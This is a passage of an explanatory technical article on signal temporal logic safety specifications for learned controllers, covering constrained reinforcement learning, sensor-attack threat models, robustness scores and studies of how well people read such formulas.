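# Formal safety specifications for learned controllers and their robustness to manipulated sensor inputs

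## What are learned controllers, safety constraints and manipulated sensors?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that uses sensor readings to control a physical system such as a car, drone, walking robot or insulin pump. Engineers train it on recorded data, or by letting it try actions and scoring the results, instead of writing its rules by hand. The systems it controls are called cyber-physical systems, meaning physical processes that software controls through sensors and actuators (parts that act on the world, such as motors, brakes and pumps).

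A formal safety specification is a requirement on such a system, written in a language exact enough for a computer to check whether a run of the system meets it. One such language is signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses requirements on real-valued quantities over time, such as "always stay more than 2 metres from the wall". Exact requirements matter for learned controllers because nobody can inspect a neural network and read the rules it follows. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists three familiar problems with learned robot controllers: they are hard to interpret, they perform badly in situations unlike their training, and deliberate changes to their inputs can make them behave wrongly. The last is a safety problem because a controller depends entirely on its sensors, and people can tamper with them.

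### The closed loop

Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. Sensors measure the plant, the controller turns the measurements into an action, and the actuators carry it out. This changes the plant's condition, which the sensors then measure again. This cycle, called the closed loop, runs fast. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks in simulation to control a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran them on the real machines. The humanoid's network outputs target joint positions 50 times a second, and the drone's outputs velocity commands 100 times a second. Conventional low-level controllers track those targets.

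A road vehicle has more stages between sensor and brake. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a typical chain in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, produces a cloud of points. A detection network draws boxes around the objects in the cloud, and a tracker links the boxes from one moment to the next and estimates speeds. A safety controller then decides whether to brake, using only the estimated positions and speeds and the state of its own car. It has no access to the raw points or the other cars' true positions.

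The true state is the physical situation, such as a car's position, its speed and what is in front of it. The observation is what the sensors report, which may be noisy or false. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. If the coordinates are wrong, a route that looks clear can run into a wall. At time step $t$, the controller $\pi$ chooses the action $a_t = \pi(o_t)$ from the observation $o_t$, but the next state $s_{t+1}$ physically depends on the true state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$.

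Many papers use one symbol for both the true state and the observation. Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat the two as interchangeable because they assume the sensor noise is negligible. This simplification is fair as long as nobody alters the readings. If someone does, "more than 2 metres from the wall" could refer to a car's true distance or to the distance calculated from its GPS readings, and only the true distance determines whether the car is safe.

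### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In this setting, the learned controller is called the policy, a function that maps what the program observes to what it does. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. The expected return is the average over everything random, including the starting position and the behaviour of the environment.

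A single reward is an awkward place to put safety. Jiang and colleagues take the case of a vehicle with a reward for reaching its target quickly and a requirement to avoid obstacles. Arriving late and crashing are both failures, but nobody would trade one against the other at a fixed rate. So researchers add a second number, the cost, which charges for unsafe events, and keep it apart from the reward. The result is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the standard model of safe reinforcement learning. ("Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action.) In the version that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, present as one of the most popular, the problem is

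$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost, $T$ the length of an episode (one run from start to finish) and $d$ the limit on cost. In words: collect as much reward as possible, on average, while keeping the average total cost at or below $d$.

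### Why an average limit is not "never"

The trouble is in the second $\mathbb{E}$. The constraint limits an average over many episodes, and it promises nothing about any one of them.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example of how a limit on average damage differs from one that must hold with probability one. At each step, the policy can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right, which stops both. If average damage is limited to $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$, that probability is 5/6 and the average damage is exactly 5, but one episode in six has no damage, about one in three has more than 5, and about one in forty has 20 or more. If the limit of 5 must hold with probability one, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is 5 every time.

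Averaging also happens within an episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) notes that a limit on total cost lets low cost at one step offset excess cost at another.

A positive limit is sensible for some costs. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before the battery runs out. But the paper argues that no amount of catastrophic failure, such as collisions with people, is acceptable. Most earlier work nevertheless sets a positive limit, such as the 25 common in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated test tasks. If every unsafe time step costs 1, a policy can meet a limit of 25 by being unsafe for 25 steps in every episode, or for 250 steps in one episode out of ten.

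The strict requirement is that the probability of ever incurring a cost is zero. Wagner and colleagues point out that the CMDP can express this by setting $d = 0$. Costs are never negative, so an average cost of zero rules out any unsafe step. Training a controller to meet that limit is harder, and they say existing methods either keep violating the constraint or produce controllers so cautious that they barely do the task.

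Between "on average" and "never" there is a useful middle position, the chance constraint, which requires the probability of any violation during an episode to stay below some $\delta$. A small enough average limit implies it. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Whenever anything unsafe happens, $N$ is at least 1, so

$$\Pr[N \ge 1] \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

An average of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation. An average of 25 guarantees nothing, because the resulting bound on the probability is above 1. The converse does not hold. A policy that fails in one episode out of a hundred and then stays unsafe for 50 steps averages half an unsafe step per episode. Mestres and colleagues stress that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent, but they still used a cumulative cost built on this inequality for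 their robots. Training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, which they suggest may be because its signal is so sparse.

An STL formula that begins with "always" sits at the strict end. One bad moment violates it for the whole run.

### Two models of a false reading

Anyone who claims that a controller withstands sensor manipulation needs to state what the attacker can do. Research in this area mostly uses one of two very different assumptions about the attacker's abilities.

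In the bounded-change model, the attacker may alter every reading, but only slightly. Zhang and colleagues gave this model its usual form in reinforcement learning. The policy receives an altered observation from a permitted set around the true state, and the environment carries on from the true state. They restrict the set because unlimited changes can make the problem trivial: if the observation can be anything, it carries no information and no policy can use it. The usual restriction is

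$$\|o_t - s_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which says that no single entry of the observation may differ from its true value by more than $\epsilon$. This $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. If a distance sensor should read 2.0 metres and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the attacker can make it read anything from 1.9 to 2.1. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) adopts the same restriction and cites a string of earlier papers that do so too. The budget applies to each time step separately, so the attacker can push every reading the same way for the whole run. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) states the attacker's goal accordingly: find a sequence of changes, each within the budget, that brings the system into an unsafe state.

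In the few-sensors model, the attacker controls only some of the sensors but can make those read anything at all. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, write the measurements as

$$y_t = C x_t + e_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the true state, the matrix $C$ describes what each sensor measures, and $e_t$ is whatever the attacker adds. At most $k$ sensors ever have a nonzero entry in $e_t$. The defender knows the number $k$ but not which sensors they are, and the attacker cannot switch to others midway.

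Redundant sensors can defend against this manipulation. Suppose a drone has three altimeters and an attacker controls one. The two good ones agree, so a majority vote recovers the height. With only two altimeters, the defender can tell that something is wrong but not which reading to discard. More generally, in the linear systems that Tan and colleagues study, if an attacker controls up to $k$ sensors, the state can still be determined with certainty as long as the readings would determine it after any $2k$ sensors were removed. Otherwise, several states may fit the data, and a cautious controller has to choose an action that is safe for all of them.

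Neither model covers every attack that the other covers. A GPS receiver that places a car in the next town exceeds any sensible error budget, but a model that allows two bad sensors covers this case because only one sensor is wrong. An error of 5 centimetres on each of forty sensor readings is within a 5-centimetre budget, but it affects far more than two sensors. A guarantee under one model therefore does not carry over to the other, and a paper with "attack" in its title may use either.

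### What the attacker knows

Jiang and colleagues classify attackers by whether they know the policy and the dynamics (how an action changes the state). A white-box attacker knows both, a grey-box attacker knows one, and a black-box attacker knows neither.

The black-box attacker in their set-up is stronger than the term suggests. It knows the STL specification that the engineers used in training, can alter every sensor, and has enough access to the environment to train a substitute for the policy, which it cannot access. Tan and colleagues let their attacker know even more, including the true state, the dynamics and the defence strategy, but limit how many sensors it can alter.

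### False readings outside the computer

For the experiments in *You Can't See Me* (2022), researchers placed a real traffic cone 2, 3 and 4 metres from a lidar and set a spoofing device beside it. They widened the slice of the lidar's view under attack until the cone's points were gone, although the cone was still there. Removing all the points took a 6-degree slice at 2 and 3 metres and a 4-degree slice at 4 metres.

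That was a small test in a controlled setting. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes attacks on a moving car using electromagnetic interference. In one scenario, the attackers drove close to the victim's car on a straight road and, within 4 metres of its lidar, could hide objects from it with a success rate above 80 per cent. The victim's car was moving at less than 10 km/h, well below motorway speed. GPS spoofing, by contrast, already happens at scale. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on work at Georgia Tech that covered 367,000 ships.

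*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes how lidar spoofing can make a car miss an object, plan its path wrongly and collide. In the review's account, this happens only if the car's software gives lidar the most weight when it combines its sensors and the attacker keeps up the attack at close range.

Ganiuly and colleagues simulated the last part of that path. They injected the typical effects of a physical attack, rather than reproducing the attack itself, and observed how the braking controller responded. In one such effect, a car disappears from the list of detected objects. With normal perception, their highway-following runs had no collisions. When the car in front vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late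 on average. The controllers were simple and hand-written, not learned, and they worked as designed.

The lidar experiments support the few-sensors model more directly than the bounded one, because deleting a traffic cone drastically changes one sensor's data rather than slightly changing every sensor's. The bounded model with a small budget better describes calibration errors, noise, or an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

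### Three questions to keep apart

A safety formula can leave out a hazard. If engineers require a car to stay 2 metres from the wall but forget about cyclists, the car can satisfy the formula and still hit a cyclist. No test or proof about the controller will reveal this omission, because each one only checks the controller against the formula.

Using the formula in training makes a controller more likely to satisfy it when the sensor readings are accurate, but does not guarantee that it will. Manganaris and colleagues therefore treat learning a policy from a specification and verifying the finished policy against it as separate tasks with separate methods.

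*Does the controller still meet the formula when the readings are false?* The answer depends on the threat model and on the size of $\epsilon$ or the number of compromised sensors, and it has to concern the true state. A controller that meets the formula when readings are accurate may violate it when they are false. For example, the simulated braking controller's rules were the same in the runs with collisions as in the runs without them.

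## How does signal temporal logic state a safety constraint and score how well it is met?

Signal temporal logic developed from linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for checking computer programs that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula describes the permitted sequences of states. It combines facts that are either true or false in a given state, using "not", "and" and "or" along with the time operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a formula that requires a robot in an office building to keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

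LTL can require a visit to the break room eventually, but not within ten minutes, because it has no measure of elapsed time. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) describes later developments as a series of departures from Pnueli's setting, where time was only an order of events, states came from a discrete set, and the answer was yes or no. Metric temporal logic attached time intervals to the operators, so that "eventually" can become "within 2 seconds". In 2004, Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic created STL by replacing the true-or-false facts with inequalities over real-valued signals. They wanted it for monitoring, and their prototype turned a formula into a program that checked recorded simulation runs. Their version still gave a yes-or-no answer, and the numerical score came a few years later.

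### What goes into a formula

An STL formula is about a signal $x$, which assigns values, such as a distance and a speed, to every moment $t$. The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality $f(x) \ge 0$ for some function $f$ that the engineer picks. "At least 2 metres from the wall" becomes $d - 2 \ge 0$, where $d$ is the distance. Engineers build larger formulas out of smaller ones. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are formulas, then so are

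$$\neg\varphi,\qquad \varphi\wedge\psi,\qquad \varphi\vee\psi,\qquad \Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\qquad \Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\qquad \varphi\;\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\;\psi.$$

From left to right, the symbols stand for not, and, or, always, eventually and until. (Many papers write G, for "globally", instead of the box and F, for "finally", instead of the diamond.) The interval $[a,b]$ counts from the moment at which one evaluates the formula. Writing $(x,t)\models\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ holds for the signal $x$ at time $t$", the yes/no rules for the time operators are:

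$$\begin{aligned}
(x,t)\models \Box_{[a,b]}\varphi &\iff \varphi \text{ holds at every } t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]\\
(x,t)\models \Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi &\iff \varphi \text{ holds at some } t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]\\
(x,t)\models \varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2 &\iff \varphi_2 \text{ holds at some } t'\in[t+a,\,t+b] \text{ and } \varphi_1 \text{ holds from } t \text{ up to } t'
\end{aligned}$$

"Not", "and" and "or" have their usual meanings, and a run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at time 0. "Until" suits permissions that depend on an event. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a robot arm that hands parts to a person. Until the arm has picked up the part, it must stay out of the zone the person reaches into.

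Operators can sit inside one another. Take

$$\Box_{[0,60]}\big(d<3.5 \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,2]}\; v\le 0.1\big),$$

where $v$ is speed in metres per second and "$A \Rightarrow B$" is shorthand for "not $A$, or $B$". It requires that whenever a cart comes within 3.5 metres of the wall during the first minute, its speed drops to 0.1 or less at some moment in the following 2 seconds. Checking it takes 62 seconds of recording, because the last of the 2-second windows opens at second 60.

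### From yes or no to a number

A yes/no answer to whether a run meets a requirement doesn't show how close the run came to failing. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals that both meet the requirement "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One meets it easily, but the other meets it so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail.

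So they gave every formula of metric temporal logic a number, and Donzé and Maler restated the rules for STL. A predicate scores by how far its inequality is from flipping. "And" becomes the smaller of two scores, "or" the larger, and "not" a minus sign. "Always" is a long "and" over moments and "eventually" a long "or":

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x)\ge 0,\,t) &= f(x(t)) & \rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\,t)\\
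\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\,t) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\} & \rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,\,t) &= \max\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\}\\
\rho(\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t') & \rho(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}$$

$$\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2,\,t)=\max_{t'\in[t+a,t+b]}\min\Big\{\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\ \min_{t''\in[t,t')}\rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big\}$$

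The result is called the robustness score. It describes one run and does not measure how well a controller withstands manipulated sensors, though the name misleads some readers into thinking it does.

Suppose a cart with accurate sensors rolls towards a wall and records its distance once a second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance − 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
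| 3.5 − distance | −4.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the smallest distance over time is 3 metres, the score for "always more than 2 metres" is the smallest value of distance − 2, which is 1. The score for "eventually less than 3.5 metres" is the largest value of 3.5 − distance, which is 0.5. Their conjunction gets the smaller score, 0.5.

Definitions of "until" differ on whether the first condition must still hold at the instant the second becomes true. Suppose the cart must stay more than 3.5 metres away until a gate opens at second 3, and "the gate is open" scores −1 before that and 1 from then on. The cart is 3 metres away when the gate opens. Under the rule above, the distance requirement lapses at that instant, so only the earlier readings of 8, 6 and 4 count and the score is 0.5. Damera and colleagues use a version in which the requirement must still hold at that instant, which gives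 a score of −0.5. The same run satisfies the requirement under one definition and violates it under the other, so anyone who uses a monitoring tool needs to know which definition it follows.

### The sign, the zero and the size

Fainekos and Pappas prove that a run with a positive score satisfies the formula and a run with a negative score violates it. Researchers call this property soundness.

A score of 0 does not show whether a formula is true. If the cart had stopped at exactly 2 metres, "always more than 2" would be false and "always at least 2" would be true, yet both would score 0. This is because the score measures the distance to the boundary of what the formula permits, not whether the boundary itself is permitted. A formula and its negation would also both score 0, though only one of them can be true. How to treat zero is therefore a matter of convention. Donzé and Maler count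 a predicate with value zero as true, whereas *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) requires a strictly positive score. The stricter convention makes more sense for a safety constraint, since at zero an arbitrarily small change can turn a satisfying run into a violating one.

The size of the score carries a guarantee too. If a run scores $r$, then every other run whose predicate values differ from it by less than $|r|$ at every moment gets the same yes or no. Any cart whose distances stay within less than 1 metre of the recorded ones also keeps more than 2 metres from the wall. (The same fact bears on errors in the readings themselves, though there it needs more care.)

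The score can be smaller than the true margin, which is how far the signal can move without violating the formula. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and the formula "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". Together the two ranges permit everything between −2 and 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 without violating the formula. But each range on its own leaves a margin of only 1, so the score is 1. They also show that the score equals the true margin when a run satisfies a formula that contains only "and" and "always", with negation applied only to individual predicates. Plain safety constraints usually have this form.

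The equality holds because Fainekos and Pappas score a predicate by its geometric distance from the boundary. In Donzé and Maler's version, the score is the value of $f$, so writing $100d - 200 \ge 0$ instead of $d - 2 \ge 0$ states the same requirement but multiplies every score by 100.

A score computed from samples also covers only the sampled moments. The cart could have rolled to 1.9 metres and back between its two readings of 3. Fainekos and Pappas show how to rule out such violations for signals whose speed of change has a known limit. If the signal cannot move further between two samples than the score allows, and the samples are close enough together for the formula's time intervals, then the continuous run also satisfies the formula.

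Calculating the score takes little computation. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler's *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the signal.

### One moment decides

The score for "always" is a minimum over time and the score for "eventually" is a maximum, so each reflects only one value. A cart that stays 3 metres from the wall scores 1 on "always more than 2", the same as the cart that started 8 metres away and came as close as 3. For "eventually", Donzé and Maler draw three signals that must be positive at some point in an interval. One is positive for most of the interval, another has a single short spike, and another rises just before the deadline. All three get the same score because they reach the same peak.

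This is arguably right for a strict safety rule, because one bad moment means a crash however good the rest of the run was. It becomes a problem when engineers compare runs or try to improve one.

The score also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose the cart must always stay more than 2 metres from the wall and slower than 3 metres per second, and its smallest margins are 1 metre and 0.2 metres per second. The score is the smaller number, 0.2, so speed looks like the critical requirement. If speed is expressed in centimetres per second instead, the same motion has a speed margin of 20, so the score rises to 1 and distance looks critical.

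The third complaint is that the score is awkward to optimise, for example when it serves as a training reward. Many methods improve a run by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes raise the score fastest. Because the score is a minimum, it depends only on the worst reading. Moving the cart's first three readings by a few centimetres leaves the score at 1, so the gradient with respect to those readings is zero. Where two readings tie for worst, as the last two do here, the gradient does not exist.

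### Smooth and averaged scores

The usual repair swaps the minimum and maximum for smooth functions that come close to them. With a sharpness setting $\beta > 0$, the log-sum-exp versions are

$$\widetilde{\max}_\beta(a_1,\dots,a_m)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{\beta a_i},\qquad \widetilde{\min}_\beta(a_1,\dots,a_m)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{-\beta a_i}.$$

As $\beta$ grows, both approach the exact values. The cart's "always more than 2" has an exact score of 1, while the smooth version gives 0.11 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 for $\beta = 10$. The smooth version is less accurate, but every reading now has some influence on the score. At $\beta = 1$, the last two readings each contribute 41 per cent of the gradient and the reading of 4 metres contributes 15 per cent. *STLCG++* (2025), which describes software for using STL in neural-network training, reports that people commonly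 start with a soft setting and sharpen it towards the end.

Soundness now depends on the operator. The smooth minimum never exceeds the true one, so the smooth score of a formula with only "and" and "always" may be too low but is never too high. The smooth maximum of $m$ values can exceed the true one by up to $\ln m/\beta$. Suppose the cart had stopped at 3.6 metres, with readings 8, 6, 4, 3.6 and 3.6. The exact score of "eventually less than 3.5" is −0.1, because the cart never gets within 3.5 metres. The smooth score is 0.92 at $\beta = 1$, which has the wrong sign, and −0.03 at $\beta = 10$, which has the right one.

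An optimiser will exploit such errors. In a simulation of a simple wheeled vehicle, Damera and colleagues used a solver to find the least-effort trajectory that kept the log-sum-exp score above the required level, and the resulting trajectory violated the specification.

Subtracting the largest possible excess, $\ln m/\beta$, from the smooth maximum makes the score sound again. It leaves another problem, which gets worse on long tasks: the gradient spreads over all the harmless moments. In Damera and colleagues' simulation of a robot arm beside a person, the share of the gradient on the violating samples fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds. Their own replacement chooses weights $p_i$ that are nonnegative and add up to 1 so as to maximise

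$$\sum_i p_i a_i-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_i p_i^2,$$

and shifts the result so that it never exceeds the true maximum. A similar construction handles the minimum. Values far enough from the extreme get a weight of exactly zero, and the share on the violating samples stayed at 1 for every length of task. The error is at most $\gamma/2$ per operator, however many samples there are. A run that passes with a margin under this score therefore has at least that margin under the exact one.

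Averaging is a different idea. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, wanted a score that rewards a run for doing well at many moments. They first rescale every signal, so that all predicate scores $\eta_i$ lie between −1 and 1. For "always" over $N$ moments the score is then

$$\eta=\begin{cases}\displaystyle\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1+\eta_i)\Big)^{1/N}-1 & \text{if every } \eta_i>0,\\[2ex] \displaystyle\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(\eta_i,0) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

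and "eventually" is its mirror image. If distances run from 0 to 10 metres, the cart's predicate scores for "more than 2" are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the averaged score is 0.27. The cart that stands at 3 metres throughout gets 0.10. The exact score could not tell these two apart.

The calculation first checks whether any moment fails, so the score has the correct sign and is sound, but it no longer gives the margin at the worst moment. Our cart has an averaged score of 0.27 although its worst moment is worth only 0.1. Averaging also shrinks failures. One reading of 1.9 metres makes the score negative whether there are five good readings or five hundred, but with five hundred the score is barely distinguishable from zero. *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) makes the same observation about a later score of this family, which uses a more general mean. Requiring that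 score to exceed a margin certifies that a run satisfies the formula, but in general does not certify that margin.

Rescaling lets a formula combine metres and metres per second, but someone still has to choose the ranges, and a different range for speed can change which requirement dominates. The averaged score also has kinks where part of the formula switches between true and false, and an optimiser repairing a violation has to pass through these points.

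A score that never exceeds the exact one is therefore better for a hard safety constraint, and averaging suits comparing runs that are already safe.

### Margins in time

The scores described so far measure how far a signal's values could shift, but not how narrowly a run met its deadline. Donzé and Maler add a fourth signal to their three, a slightly delayed copy of the one that rises just before the deadline. The copy has the same shape and peak as the original, but it misses the deadline and so violates the formula.

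Signal temporal logic can also score a formula by a margin in seconds. For a predicate at time $t$, $\theta^-$ is how long its truth value has been what it is now, and $\theta^+$ is how long it will stay that way. Both are positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The margins of a larger formula are computed from those of its parts, using the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or", and the usual rules for the other operators. If the whole formula has $\theta^- = s$, then delaying the events in the signal by less than $s$ cannot change whether the formula is true. $\theta^+$ gives the matching guarantee for events that come early.

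Suppose the constraint is that the cart must get within 3.5 metres at some point in the first 4 seconds. If the cart moves at constant speed between readings, it passes 3.5 metres at 2.5 seconds. By second 4 the predicate has been true for 1.5 seconds, so $\theta^-$ is 1.5 and the cart could arrive up to 1.5 seconds later and still meet the constraint.

Requiring a larger distance margin can leave a smaller time margin. Suppose the cart must pass the 3.5-metre mark by half a metre. It reaches 3 metres only at second 3, so the time margin drops to 1 second. Donzé and Maler compute this trade-off in general by fixing a margin in the values and calculating how much time margin remains. For a brake or an insulin pump, the time margin may well be more informative, since delays are a common cause of failure in such systems.

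### Do people understand what a formula allows?

This arithmetic takes the formula as given, whether or not it captures what its writer wanted. Advocates of formal specifications often argue that people can judge this by reading the formula. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) collected 25 papers which claim that temporal logic makes systems interpretable to humans. None had tested the claim on humans other than the authors, so Siu and colleagues tested it in an experiment.

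The researchers recruited 62 adults, most of them from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and also invited people from formal-methods groups. Each participant judged 30 cases, each with a starting map for a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to bring the flag home while avoiding the stationary red agents. Participants chose between three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some such plan can lose, or no plan can meet it. They saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

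People were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points between participants. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so the unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the errors.

Participants also tended to err in the dangerous direction. They were more often right than wrong when a specification was valid, but more often wrong when it allowed blue to lose. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right.

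Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. That would be a natural mistake, because a formula permits everything it does not forbid. A cart that approaches a wall carefully and one that speeds towards it and stops 2.01 metres away can both satisfy "always more than 2 metres and eventually less than 3.5", though the formula sounds like a description of only the first.

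*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples helps people judge specifications. Its 55 adult participants played a game similar to the one in the earlier study, but with only two answers, valid or invalid. One group just answered. A second had to draw three winning trajectories before calling a specification valid, or one losing trajectory before calling it invalid. A third did the same with software that rejected any trajectory that did not meet the specification. The groups scored 62, 66 and 67 per cent, differences too small to be significant. Since guessing would score 50 per cent, these results are hardly further above chance than those in the earlier study. In the group that drew trajectories without feedback, 34 per cent of the trajectories did not meet the specification.

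The games were simple and most players were new to the notation, so the percentages do not apply to engineers who check a car's braking rule. But a real braking rule involves messier physics and a vaguer intention, and the experts' results in the earlier study gave little reason to think that training alone solves the problem.

Tools such as *STL Debugger* may help people write correct formulas. The user writes a formula, inspects its meaning through examples, and revises it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which presents STL formulas for dangerous traffic situations, reports that the tool helped the research team correct its drafts, even though the team had backgrounds in logic.

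### Formulas from English and from data

Language models can draft an STL formula from an English sentence, so people don't have to write the notation themselves. But English is less precise than STL, so the draft has to settle points that the sentence leaves open. For example, "if the cart comes within 3.5 metres of the wall, it must stop within 2 seconds" has at least two reasonable translations. One is the nested formula from earlier, with $\Diamond_{[0,2]}\,v\le 0.1$. The other is stricter and ends in $\Diamond_{[0,2]}\Box_{[0,10]}\,v\le 0.1$, which requires the cart to stay stopped for 10 seconds. A cart that creeps into the wall, halting momentarily every two seconds, satisfies the looser formula but violates the stricter one. Comparing a model's output with a reference formula will not reveal the difference if the reference also uses the looser reading.

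People also make such mistakes. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which students and researchers trained in LTL made many kinds of errors when translating English into formulas. They did much better when translating formulas into English. Still, having the model translate its formula back into English for a human to approve seems unlikely to help, because capture-the-flag participants who read specifications as English text did no better than those who read the symbols.

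Showing people example behaviour looks more promising. Siu and colleagues suggest letting people choose between several candidate specifications, each presented with example runs. For the cart, one run with a momentary halt is enough to show how the two translations differ. Hurley and colleagues propose using the robustness score to find such examples automatically. Runs that score barely above zero only just satisfy the formula, and they are where it is most likely to differ from what its writer intended. Such a search would find the cart that brakes at 2.01 metres. Neither group has yet tested whether these aids improve people's judgement.

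Engineers can also use recorded runs to choose the numbers in a formula. In parameter mining, they fix the formula's form and look for numbers that make it true of the recordings. Donzé and Maler describe a version from systems biology that replaces all the constants in a formula with parameters and computes every setting for which a given run satisfies the formula. For the cart and the template "always more than $c$ metres", every $c$ below 3 works. If a second safe run came as close as 2.4 metres, only values below 2.4 would fit both runs, and the tightest formula would set $c$ just under 2.4.

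When a constraint has two open numbers, there may be no single tightest choice. The original cart meets "within $T$ seconds, less than $c$ metres" for any $c$ above 6 when $T = 1$, above 4 when $T = 2$, and above 3 when $T = 3$. Someone has to decide whether a tight deadline or a tight distance matters more.

Other methods learn the form of the formula as well. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* uses a neural network to find formulas that sort signals into classes, such as normal and faulty. The learned formulas can be hard to read. Siu and colleagues quote one that in effect requires $v_y$ to stay at or above 3.31 from time 473 to 490 if $z$ stays below 1.69 from 470 to 491, and otherwise requires $y$ to fall below 10.54 at some moment between 473 and 491.

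Another weakness of mining only from safe runs is that they do not show where danger begins. If every recorded driver kept 10 metres from the wall, the tightest formula requires almost 10 metres, and a safe approach to 5 metres violates it. If one driver came within half a metre without crashing, that run counts as safe, and the mined limit drops to half a metre.

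## How is a formula turned into a reward or a constraint for training?

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a reward arrives after every action and depends only on the current state and action. An STL score breaks both assumptions because it is computed over a whole run, so it arrives only at the end and depends on earlier steps as well as the current one.

The right action for satisfying a formula can depend on the time left and on what has already happened, as well as on the current state. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the formula "eventually $x > 3$ within $T$ steps". Suppose $x$ is now 2. If one step remains, the controller has to move towards 3 at once. If nearly all the steps remain, it can wait or even move away. If $x$ passed 3 earlier in the run, the controller has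 nothing left to do.

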